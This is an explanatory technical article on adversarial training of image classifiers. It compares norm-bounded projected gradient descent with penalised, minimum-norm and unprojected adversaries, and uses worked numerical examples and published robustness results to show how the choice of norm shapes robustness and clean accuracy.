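# Norm-bounded and unconstrained adversaries in adversarial training: how projection, penalties and free search affect robustness and clean accuracy

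## What adversarial training asks of its adversary, and why the adversary needs a limit

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to give correct answers despite small, deliberate changes to its inputs. In ordinary training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters on labelled examples to lower the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Adversarial training adds a step before each adjustment, in which a search procedure called the adversary alters the examples to raise the current network's loss. The optimiser then uses the altered examples with their original labels. The changes that the network learns to withstand depend on where the adversary is allowed to search, which someone must decide before training.

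Adversarial training is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system give a wrong output. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner after the addition of noise too faint to see. They credit the first observation of this weakness in deep networks to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example as an altered input that lies within a small distance ε of a natural one and that the network misclassifies.

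### A four-pixel picture

Suppose a very simple classifier has to tell pictures with a bright top from pictures with a bright bottom. Each picture is greyscale and has four pixels, two above two, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The classifier adds up the top row, subtracts the bottom row, and outputs "top" if the score is positive. A picture with 0.9 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.2 in the bottom row scores 1.4.

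If we darken both top pixels by 0.1 and brighten both bottom pixels by 0.1, the change is a perturbation, δ, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.1. A perturbation that darkens one pixel by 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged has the same ℓ1 norm, twice the ℓ2 norm and four times the ℓ∞ norm, so whether it counts as small depends on the norm.

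A norm ball of radius ε holds all the perturbations whose norm is at most ε. In the ℓ∞ case, each pixel may move by up to ε independently of the others. The worst perturbation for a linear classifier moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4ε for the four-pixel classifier. That classifier is still correct at ε = 0.1, with a score of 1.0, but its score reaches zero at ε = 0.35. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and the sum of the absolute weights is usually far larger, so the same ε lowers the score much more. One hypothesis in the lecture notes is that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are roughly linear over short distances.

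A threat model defines which perturbations the network is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, even if they have no interest in security, because a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For the small picture, the attacker might aim for any wrong answer, have full access to the weights, and be able to make an ℓ∞ change of at most 0.1.

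Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, their larger network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 3.5% against an attack of 20 gradient steps that could move each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. After adversarial training, the same architecture had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%.

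Robust accuracy has to be stated together with the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues also trained that architecture against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an adversary that takes a single step. The trained network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, but none under a seven-step attack. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better search can lower.

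### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the whole procedure into one formula. Write θ for the network's parameters, x for an input, y for its label, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations. Training should solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem, the maximum inside the brackets, is to find the allowed perturbation of one input that most raises the current network's loss. The outer problem, the minimum, is to find parameters that make this worst loss, averaged over the data, as low as possible. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The form is useful for robustness because a low worst-case average limits the average loss under any perturbations in S, including those from attacks nobody has yet invented.

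The four-pixel picture shows how the inner problem changes the answer to the outer one. Suppose a second classifier uses only the left column and subtracts the bottom pixel from the top one. It scores 0.8 on the clean picture, lower than the 1.4 of the classifier above. But its absolute weights sum to 2, so an ℓ∞ adversary can lower its score by only 2ε. At ε = 0.38 the adversary pushes the four-pixel score to −0.12, which makes the answer wrong, while the left-column score stays positive at 0.04. The min-max objective therefore gives the optimiser a reason to prefer the left column that training on clean pictures alone does not.

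The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. The usual approximation for deep networks is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

### Training on the worst case found

The outer problem needs a gradient, and it is not obvious how to differentiate a maximum whose location shifts every time the parameters change. A classical result of John Danskin from 1967 settles the matter under certain conditions. Suppose that S is compact (for perturbations, closed and bounded), that the loss is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

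$$\nabla_{\theta}\, \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;=\; \nabla_{\theta}\, L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y).$$

For each batch, adversarial training finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed, and differentiates the loss as if the altered input were an ordinary training example.

Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. Components such as ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and this problem does seem minor. A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima. They reply that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so training on it makes progress within that region. That is much less than progress over all of S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal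 perturbation can yield a useless direction, and gives a case in which the direction is zero and training stalls. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on good results in practice.

Even with a perfect adversary, a training step can raise the worst-case loss when perturbations tie. Suppose perturbations A and B both attain the worst loss, and the network has two parameters. The gradient of the loss is (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B. A small step of size η against A's gradient lowers the loss at A by 5η but raises the loss at B by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises however small η is. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), would have lowered both losses. Danskin's theorem has a version for ties, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019)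 states for losses convex in the parameters. In this version, the gradient is replaced by the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied perturbations. The theorem does not guarantee that a step against any given member of this set lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues had claimed otherwise in a corollary. They proved that a step along the gradient at a maximiser raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that the opposite step lowers it. That inference is guaranteed only when there is a single maximiser. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample and a method that looks for a direction that works against many perturbations at once. The method made networks robust faster than PGD training did, but only early in training and on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation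 (a common rescaling of a network's internal signals). On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

When the adversary and classifier take turns giving their best response, the process may also never converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, even for a linear classifier in a setting where a robust equilibrium exists. The case for training on the maximiser is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily over training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly. This makes it plausible that PGD gets close to the worst case, but it doesn't rule out a much worse perturbation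 that gradient steps seldom reach.

### What happens without a limit

The compactness condition already limits what S can be. For images, the pixel range bounds S, since every altered value must stay between 0 and 1, so a maximum exists. But this bound is too loose to be useful. As *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out, an adversary with no further constraint can replace the picture with any other picture. In the four-pixel example, it could swap the rows, and the optimiser would then train on a picture with a bright bottom and the label "top". The min-max objective makes sense only if the label stays correct for everything in S.

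A radius can be too large in the same way. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 or more can turn every picture into the same uniform grey square. A classifier has to give that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes, no classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The reported accuracy was that high because the paper's experiments had tested only against FGSM, a weak attack.

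Some pictures become impossible to classify robustly at a smaller radius. An adversary can turn two pictures with different labels into the same picture once the radius is half the distance between them. The four-pixel picture and its copy with the rows swapped differ by at most 0.8 in any pixel, so at ε = 0.4 both can become the same grey square. The left-column classifier labels both correctly under any perturbation smaller than 0.4, so it is as robust on this pair as any classifier can be.

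A norm bound only approximates the set of changes that keep the label true. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited, and note that altered malware must still do its damage, no matter how much of the program has changed. They still defend norm balls because the definition is precise and a network that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

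### Four ways to set the limit

An adversary can work under any of the following limits, with pixel values kept between 0 and 1 throughout.

- It can maximise the loss inside a ball, projecting back to the nearest point of the ball after any step that leaves it:
 $$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$
- It can subtract a penalty, γ times a distance d, from the loss that it maximises:
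 $$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \gamma\, d(x, x+\delta).$$
- It can look for the smallest perturbation that makes the network's answer f wrong:
 $$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y.$$
- It can take T gradient steps of step size α and then stop, wherever it has got to:
 $$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y), \qquad t = 0,\dots,T-1.$$

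The norm ball remains the standard choice, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) starts from it. "Unconstrained" covers penalised, minimum-norm and unprojected adversaries, which have little in common except that none has a fixed ball.

If the four-pixel classifier's loss is minus its score, three adversaries move each pixel by 0.1: one limited to an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, one with a penalty on squared Euclidean distance with γ = 5, and one that takes ten unprojected steps with α = 0.01. The minimum-norm adversary moves each pixel by just over 0.35, the point at which the classifier's answer changes. Doubling all the classifier's weights changes none of its answers and leaves the ball-limited and minimum-norm perturbations the same, but the penalised and unprojected perturbations grow to 0.2. These last two adversaries can therefore become stronger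 or weaker during training merely because the scale of the loss has drifted.

The literature does not use these words consistently. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) calls a penalty method "unconstrained" that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had used to approximate the minimum-norm problem, so one algorithm falls under two of the four limits. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) also looks for the smallest perturbation, but by projecting onto a ball whose radius it keeps adjusting. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) uses "unbounded" for its attack without a norm projection. By an "unconstrained attacker", Carlini and colleagues mean someone who might flip bits in the network's weights. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the projection in "projected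 gradient descent" only clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1, with no norm ball, so readers who see the name in an older paper should check what the projection is onto.

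## Projected gradient descent inside a norm ball, step by step

Inside a norm ball, PGD steps uphill to increase the loss. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the usual aim is to make a function smaller. Given an input x with label y, a radius ε, a step size α and a step count T, one round of PGD training runs as follows.

1. Draw a random perturbation δ from the ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at x + δ.
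3. Add to δ the step of length α that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear.
4. If δ now lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball.
5. Clip every value of x + δ to the valid range, which for pixels is 0 to 1.
6. Repeat items 2 to 5 until T steps are complete.
7. Update the network's parameters on x + δ with the original label y.

Only item 7 changes the network. Each repetition of items 2 to 5 takes one forward and one backward pass, so a training update with a seven-step adversary takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. The clipping in item 5 can't push δ back out of the ball, because the clean value already lies in the valid range. Clipping therefore moves each altered value towards its clean one, which can only shrink δ.

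### Steps and projections in three norms

The plainest step would be α times the gradient. But gradients at the data points are typically too small for that to make good progress, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes. The usual remedy is to fix the length of the step and take only its direction from the gradient. The result is the steepest-ascent step

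$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|\le\alpha} \; g^{\top}v,$$

where the norm is normally the one that defines the ball. The projection uses Euclidean distance to decide which point of the ball is nearest, whatever the norm. For the three common norms, the formulas are:

- **ℓ∞.** The step is $v = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which moves every coordinate by α. The projection cuts each coordinate of δ to the interval from −ε to ε.
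- **ℓ2.** The step is $v = \alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$, the gradient rescaled to length α. The projection is $\varepsilon\,\delta/\max(\varepsilon, \|\delta\|_2)$, which shortens δ to length ε if it is longer.
- **ℓ1.** The step is $v = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,e_i$, where i is the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient and $e_i$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the ℓ1 norm of δ exceeds ε, the projection replaces each $\delta_i$ with $\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\max(|\delta_i|-\eta,\,0)$, with η chosen so that the new ℓ1 norm is exactly ε.

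Computing η requires sorting the absolute values of the entries of δ in descending order, $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots$. If ρ is the largest j for which $a_j > (a_1+\dots+a_j-\varepsilon)/j$, then $\eta = (a_1+\dots+a_\rho-\varepsilon)/\rho$. For δ = (1, −0.6, 0.2) and ε = 1, the condition holds for the two largest values but not for 0.2, so η = (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3 and the projection is (0.7, −0.3, 0).

Because the step length is fixed, doubling the loss doesn't change the steps. In practice, the scale of the loss can matter when a network is extremely confident, because its gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving no direction to step in. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrate this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. On one CIFAR-10 network, almost every gradient entry vanished, and PGD was ineffective until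 they divided the network's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change its answers.

The ℓ1 step changes one coordinate at a time, which is slow on an image with thousands of them. It can also get stuck. If the pixel with the largest gradient is already white and the step would brighten it, clipping undoes the step, and the next step selects the same pixel again. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* speeds up the attack by changing between 5 and 20 coordinates at once. When it changes k coordinates, each moves by α/k, so the ℓ1 length of the step is still α. To avoid getting stuck, it allows only coordinates that can still move within the pixel range.

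### The gradient (3, −4, 0)

Suppose the loss is linear and its gradient is (3, −4, 0). Raising the first coordinate by 1 adds 3 to the loss, lowering the second by 1 adds 4, and the third makes no difference. With a radius of 1, the best perturbations are:

- (1, −1, 0) in the ℓ∞ ball, for a gain of 3 + 4 = 7, since every coordinate may use the whole radius;
- (0.6, −0.8, 0) in the ℓ2 ball, for a gain of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5;
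- (0, −1, 0) in the ℓ1 ball, for a gain of 4, since the coordinates share one budget and the second gives the best return on it.

The gains 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the gradient. This is what it means for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ to be dual to each other and for ℓ2 to be its own dual. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general rule:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g^{\top}\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

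where 1/∞ counts as 0. The proof is Hölder's inequality, which bounds $g^{\top}\delta$ by $\|g\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, together with the fact that some δ reaches the bound. For the ℓ1 ball the inequality is easy to see directly: the sum of the products $g_i\delta_i$ can't exceed the largest $|g_i|$ times the sum of the $|\delta_i|$. The four-pixel classifier followed the same rule when an ℓ∞ adversary lowered its score by ε times the sum of its absolute weights.

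At equal radius, the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball, so the gains of 7, 5 and 4 have to come out in that order and shouldn't be read as a ranking of how dangerous the norms are. In practice, researchers give the norms very different radii. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* uses 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10.

### Two projected steps by hand

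With a linear loss, one step of length ε from the clean input already reaches the best perturbation. To make a second step worthwhile, bend the loss a little:

$$L(\delta) = 3\delta_1 - 3\delta_1^2 - 4\delta_2.$$

Its gradient is (3 − 6δ₁, −4, 0), which at δ = 0 is again (3, −4, 0). Raising δ₁ now helps the attack only up to 0.5 and hurts it after that. This example uses ε = 1 and α = 0.75, starts at zero rather than at random to keep the numbers simple, and ignores the pixel range.

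In the ℓ∞ ball, the first step goes to (0.75, −0.75, 0), which is inside the ball, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The gradient there is (−1.5, −4, 0). Its first coordinate has changed sign because the step overshot 0.5 in that coordinate. The second step goes to (0, −1.5, 0), which the projection moves back to (0, −1, 0). The results for the other two balls follow.

| Ball | After step 1 | Step 2 before projection | Step 2 after projection | Loss after step 2 | Highest loss in the ball |
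|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.75, −0.75, 0) | (0, −1.5, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| ℓ2 | (0.45, −0.60, 0) | (0.51, −1.35, 0) | (0.35, −0.94, 0) | 4.43 | 4.45 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.75, 0) | (0, −1.5, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The ℓ∞ ball is the largest of the three and contains the highest loss, but after two steps ℓ∞ PGD has reached a lower loss than ℓ2 PGD. The ball limits the loss the adversary can reach, and the step size affects how close it gets to that limit.

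### Step size, step count and random start

The steps must add up to at least the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 levels out of 255 in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8 levels. Each colour value can therefore travel 14 levels, which is enough to reach either limit from the centre but not to cross the ball's full width of 16 levels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* uses 40 steps of 0.003 for ℓ∞, 50 steps of 0.05 for ℓ2 and 50 steps of 1 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, so the total travel is between four and five times the radius.

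Within that budget, large steps overshoot and small steps may run out before the attack makes much progress. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. A step of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts at 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. It was the stronger attack on most of the networks, but the difference was small. With the usual cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best fixed-step version.

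*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* claims instead that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. But its Auto-PGD figures look doubtful. For one CIFAR-10 network, it reports 69.35% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD, while Croce and Hein measured 61.74% with the same loss and radius but fewer steps. Robust accuracy under fixed-step PGD was 62.02% on that network, so the two attacks are probably about equally strong there.

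Extra steps bring quickly diminishing returns. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are tiny, and they warn against judging an attack by its step count. *Stop Walking in Circles!* tested twelve adversarially robust networks with steps of ε/4 and found that, among the images PGD got misclassified, the median needed only two or three steps. A short search is therefore a reasonable adversary for training, though it misses some perturbations. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against the 7-step attack used in its training and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

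The random start matters because the loss has many local maxima, and different starts lead to different ones. Training uses each image many times, and the adversary draws a new start each time. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch.

Restarts can strengthen the attack at test time, but how much depends on the network. On one MNIST network, robust accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from a single start. Increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered it to 91.8%, while 20 restarts of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%. *Stop Walking in Circles!* tried random restarts on seven CIFAR networks, and they lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

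### Why PGD sits on the boundary and can cycle there

ℓ∞ PGD moves each coordinate of δ in the same direction at every step while the sign of its gradient stays the same, until the projection stops it at ε or −ε. After a few steps, many coordinates are at these limits, so δ is on the boundary of the ball.

*Stop Walking in Circles!* also offers a geometric reason. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The share of the ℓ∞ ball in which every value changes by at most 99% of the limit is 0.99 to the power 3,072, or less than one part in ten trillion. But this argument applies to points drawn at random, and PGD doesn't choose its steps at random, so the steady gradient signs seem the better explanation.

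A fixed step size also causes trouble at the boundary. The ℓ∞ run above had reached (0, −1, 0), where the gradient is (3, −4, 0), so the third step goes to (0.75, −1, 0) after projection, with a loss of 4.56. The first coordinate has overshot again, and the fourth step goes back to (0, −1, 0). From then on PGD alternates between these two points, while the highest loss, 4.75, is between them at (0.5, −1, 0). If the network's answer changes only once the loss passes 4.6, a thousand steps of 0.75 will make the image look robust, even though four steps of 0.25 would have landed exactly on the maximum.

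A step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop. If the loop contained no misclassified image the first time, continuing won't find one. *Stop Walking in Circles!* therefore proposes storing a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stopping when one recurs. Exact repeats are more likely than they sound because, starting from zero with steps of ε/4, each coordinate of the perturbation can take only nine values. The rule doesn't apply to PGD with momentum, where the next step also depends on the previous one.

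With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, the rule gave the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD on all twelve networks. It removed about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet networks, but less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, because PGD seldom entered a cycle there before the limit. Many cycles had length two, like the one above, and cycles of four or more were much more common on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. No cycles appeared in the interior of the ball.

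Cycle detection is unlikely to save much time in adversarial training, although the paper suggests that stopping early could help there too. On all twelve networks, PGD took more than 30 steps to repeat itself on the median image that withstood the attack, and a seven-step adversary finishes long before that.

### The universal first-order adversary

PGD owes much of its standing to a 2017 claim about the inner maximisation. Earlier researchers had assumed this problem was intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to one-step adversaries. Mądry and colleagues examined the loss itself inside the ball, in part through the 100,000 random starts whose final losses clustered tightly.

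The runs ended at many separate maxima with nearly equal loss. The distances between the final perturbations were close to those between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees, as is typical of unrelated directions in high dimensions. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

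From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every such "first-order" attack, and in that sense PGD is a universal adversary. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a cipher need only withstand attackers with limited computing power.

Their results made the conjecture attractive. The MNIST network, trained with the settings above, had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and a robust accuracy of 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. An attack with a different loss function fooled this network and the CIFAR-10 one slightly less often than PGD did. However, the networks had to be large enough, because small ones trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could be trained normally.

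For ℓ∞ attacks at the training radius, the conjecture has held up fairly well. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, an ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack, on networks from Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. One gradient-based attack lowered it to 44.28% alone, so the gradient-free attack can have added very little. On MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, and the gradient-free attack accounted for almost all of the drop. It lowered accuracy to 88.56% alone, while the best gradient-based attack in the ensemble reached only 90.57%. More recently, *Stop Walking in Circles!* found fixed-step PGD within one point of a stronger ensemble on four of its five ImageNet networks.

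PGD is a much less reliable test of robustness in other norms. Mądry and colleagues reported quite good accuracy for their MNIST network even against ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5, as measured with PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* trained the same architecture against the same ℓ∞ radius and tested it at an ℓ2 radius of only 2. Robust accuracy was 68.8% under PGD but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. The likely cause is that such networks learn first-layer filters that act as thresholds and remove small changes in a pixel. Where the output is flat, the gradient gives PGD no useful direction, even if a misclassified image is close by.

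The same paper has a case in which PGD fails in the norm used for training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 PGD had a robust accuracy of 69.1% under that attack and 8.4% at the same radius under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. The Pointwise result can't refute a conjecture about gradient-based attacks, but PGD also did worse than another gradient-based attack, DDN, on ℓ2 perturbations of this network. Accuracy was 28.9% under the paper's PGD and 0.1% under DDN, so training against PGD had mostly made the network robust to PGD itself.

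## Choosing the norm: how its shape changes the perturbation and the trained network

Adversarial perturbations of images differ in the same way as the best perturbations for the gradient (3, −4, 0). An ℓ∞ adversary changes almost the whole image slightly, an ℓ2 adversary follows the gradient and changes a few coordinates much more than the rest, and an ℓ1 adversary changes only a few coordinates.

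At the CIFAR-10 radii given earlier, an ℓ1 adversary with a radius of 12 can change 12 of an image's 3,072 colour values from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.03 can change each value by at most 0.03, but it can change all of them by that much, which adds up to about 92.

### What real searches return

Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, checked whether searches on deep networks behave this way. They divided the ℓ1 norm of each perturbation by its ℓ2 norm. The ratio is 1 if a single coordinate changes and √n (about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image) if all n coordinates change equally. They attacked 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, on a network without adversarial training, so that every attack succeeded. With each search method, the ratios shifted upwards from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞, as expected from the linear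 case.

The loss and the search method also affected the patterns. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss (the highest wrong output minus the correct one) changed them, and a general-purpose solver called PWCF found a wider range of patterns than Auto-PGD did with the same norm and loss. Liang and colleagues think this happens because the ball is usually much larger than necessary. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, they estimated the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes the network's answer, and the usual budget of 12 was well above the estimate for most images. A ball that large contains many successful perturbations, and the search method affects which one is found. The argument is clearest for a loss that stops growing once the answer is wrong. Cross-entropy keeps growing, which narrows the choice, but a curved loss can still have many maxima of nearly equal height.

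An adversary's strength also depends on how much of the allowed perturbation it uses. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small MNIST networks with two one-step adversaries that have the same ℓ∞ limit. FGSM moves every pixel by ε. What they call the ℓ∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies the result by ε, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full amount. For the gradient (3, −4, 0) and ε = 1, the ℓ∞ attack gives (0.75, −1, 0) and a gain of 6.25, compared with 7 for FGSM. The gap is far larger on an image, where most gradient entries are tiny compared with the largest. At the same ε, a network without adversarial training lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack.

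Networks trained against the scaled gradient looked the most robust when tested against that attack. Under FGSM at the largest radius, however, they lost 72.1 points, compared with 32.6 for networks trained against FGSM and 85.6 for those without adversarial training. Describing a network as "trained in ℓ∞" is therefore incomplete without the step rule.

### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

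A linear classifier shows what each kind of perturbation does to the weights. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the score be $w^{\top}x + b$. The margin, $y(w^{\top}x+b)$, is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by $y\,w^{\top}\delta$, and by the duality rule the largest reduction available inside a ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm of w, written $\|w\|_*$. Therefore

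$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,(w^{\top}(x+\delta)+b) = y\,(w^{\top}x+b) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*.$$

If the loss ℓ falls as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does, adversarial training minimises exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(y\,(w^{\top}x+b) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\big)\big],$$

and needs no search. This resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights, but here the penalty sits inside the loss. It has little effect through examples with a large margin, where the logistic loss is almost flat, and much more through examples near the decision boundary.

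Suppose that an example with label 1 has one feature of value 1 and 100 features of value 0.1. A "large-feature" classifier puts a weight of 1 on the large feature and ignores the rest. A "small-feature" classifier ignores the large feature and puts a weight of 0.1 on each small one. Both have a clean margin of 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At ε = 0.1, their worst-case margins are:

| Adversary | Dual norm of the weights (large-feature, small-feature) | Margin, large-feature | Margin, small-feature |
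|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm: 1 and 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm: 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ norm: 1 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The ℓ∞ adversary can erase all 100 small features because it can change each one by 0.1, while the ℓ1 adversary must divide a total change of 0.1 among them. Researchers use much larger radii for ℓ1, so a fairer comparison might use an ℓ1 radius of 1. The ℓ1 adversary can then erase the large feature, which leaves the large-feature classifier with a margin of 0, while the small-feature classifier keeps a margin of 0.9.

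Training can also mix the two. Among all classifiers with a clean margin of 1 on this example, the one with the best worst-case margin depends on the norm:

- Under ℓ∞, it puts all its weight on the large feature.
- Under ℓ2, it weights each feature in proportion to its value: 0.5 on the large one and 0.05 on each small one.
- Under ℓ1, it gives all 101 features the same weight, 1/11.

ℓ∞ training tends to drop features that are individually weak, even if they are informative together. This is one way robustness can reduce clean accuracy.

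### Spurious features and weight penalties

Sometimes the classifier is better off without the dropped features. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a linear classifier with two features. The core feature always reflects the label, while the spurious one only tends to, like the background in photographs of water birds and land birds. They trained a classifier, used it to perturb the data with a single step, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested the second on data in which the spurious feature had no relation to the label. To compare the norms fairly, they set the ℓ2 radius to √d times the ℓ∞ radius, where d is the number of dimensions.

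Perturbations in either norm could make the second classifier less accurate on the shifted test data when the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature and strongly correlated with the label. But ℓ∞ perturbations helped when the correlation was moderate or the core feature was easier to separate. ℓ2 perturbations brought no consistent gain. Ordinary adversarial training, which computes new perturbations at every step, gave matching results.

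The formulas suggest a reason. An ℓ∞ perturbation moves both features by the same amount, so the weaker signal loses a larger share of its strength. An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Because the spurious feature is sometimes wrong, the first classifier gives it less weight than its separability would justify, so the ℓ2 perturbation removes a larger share of the core feature's signal. Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data because separability is hard to measure in real photographs, so this explanation is still a hypothesis for image classifiers.

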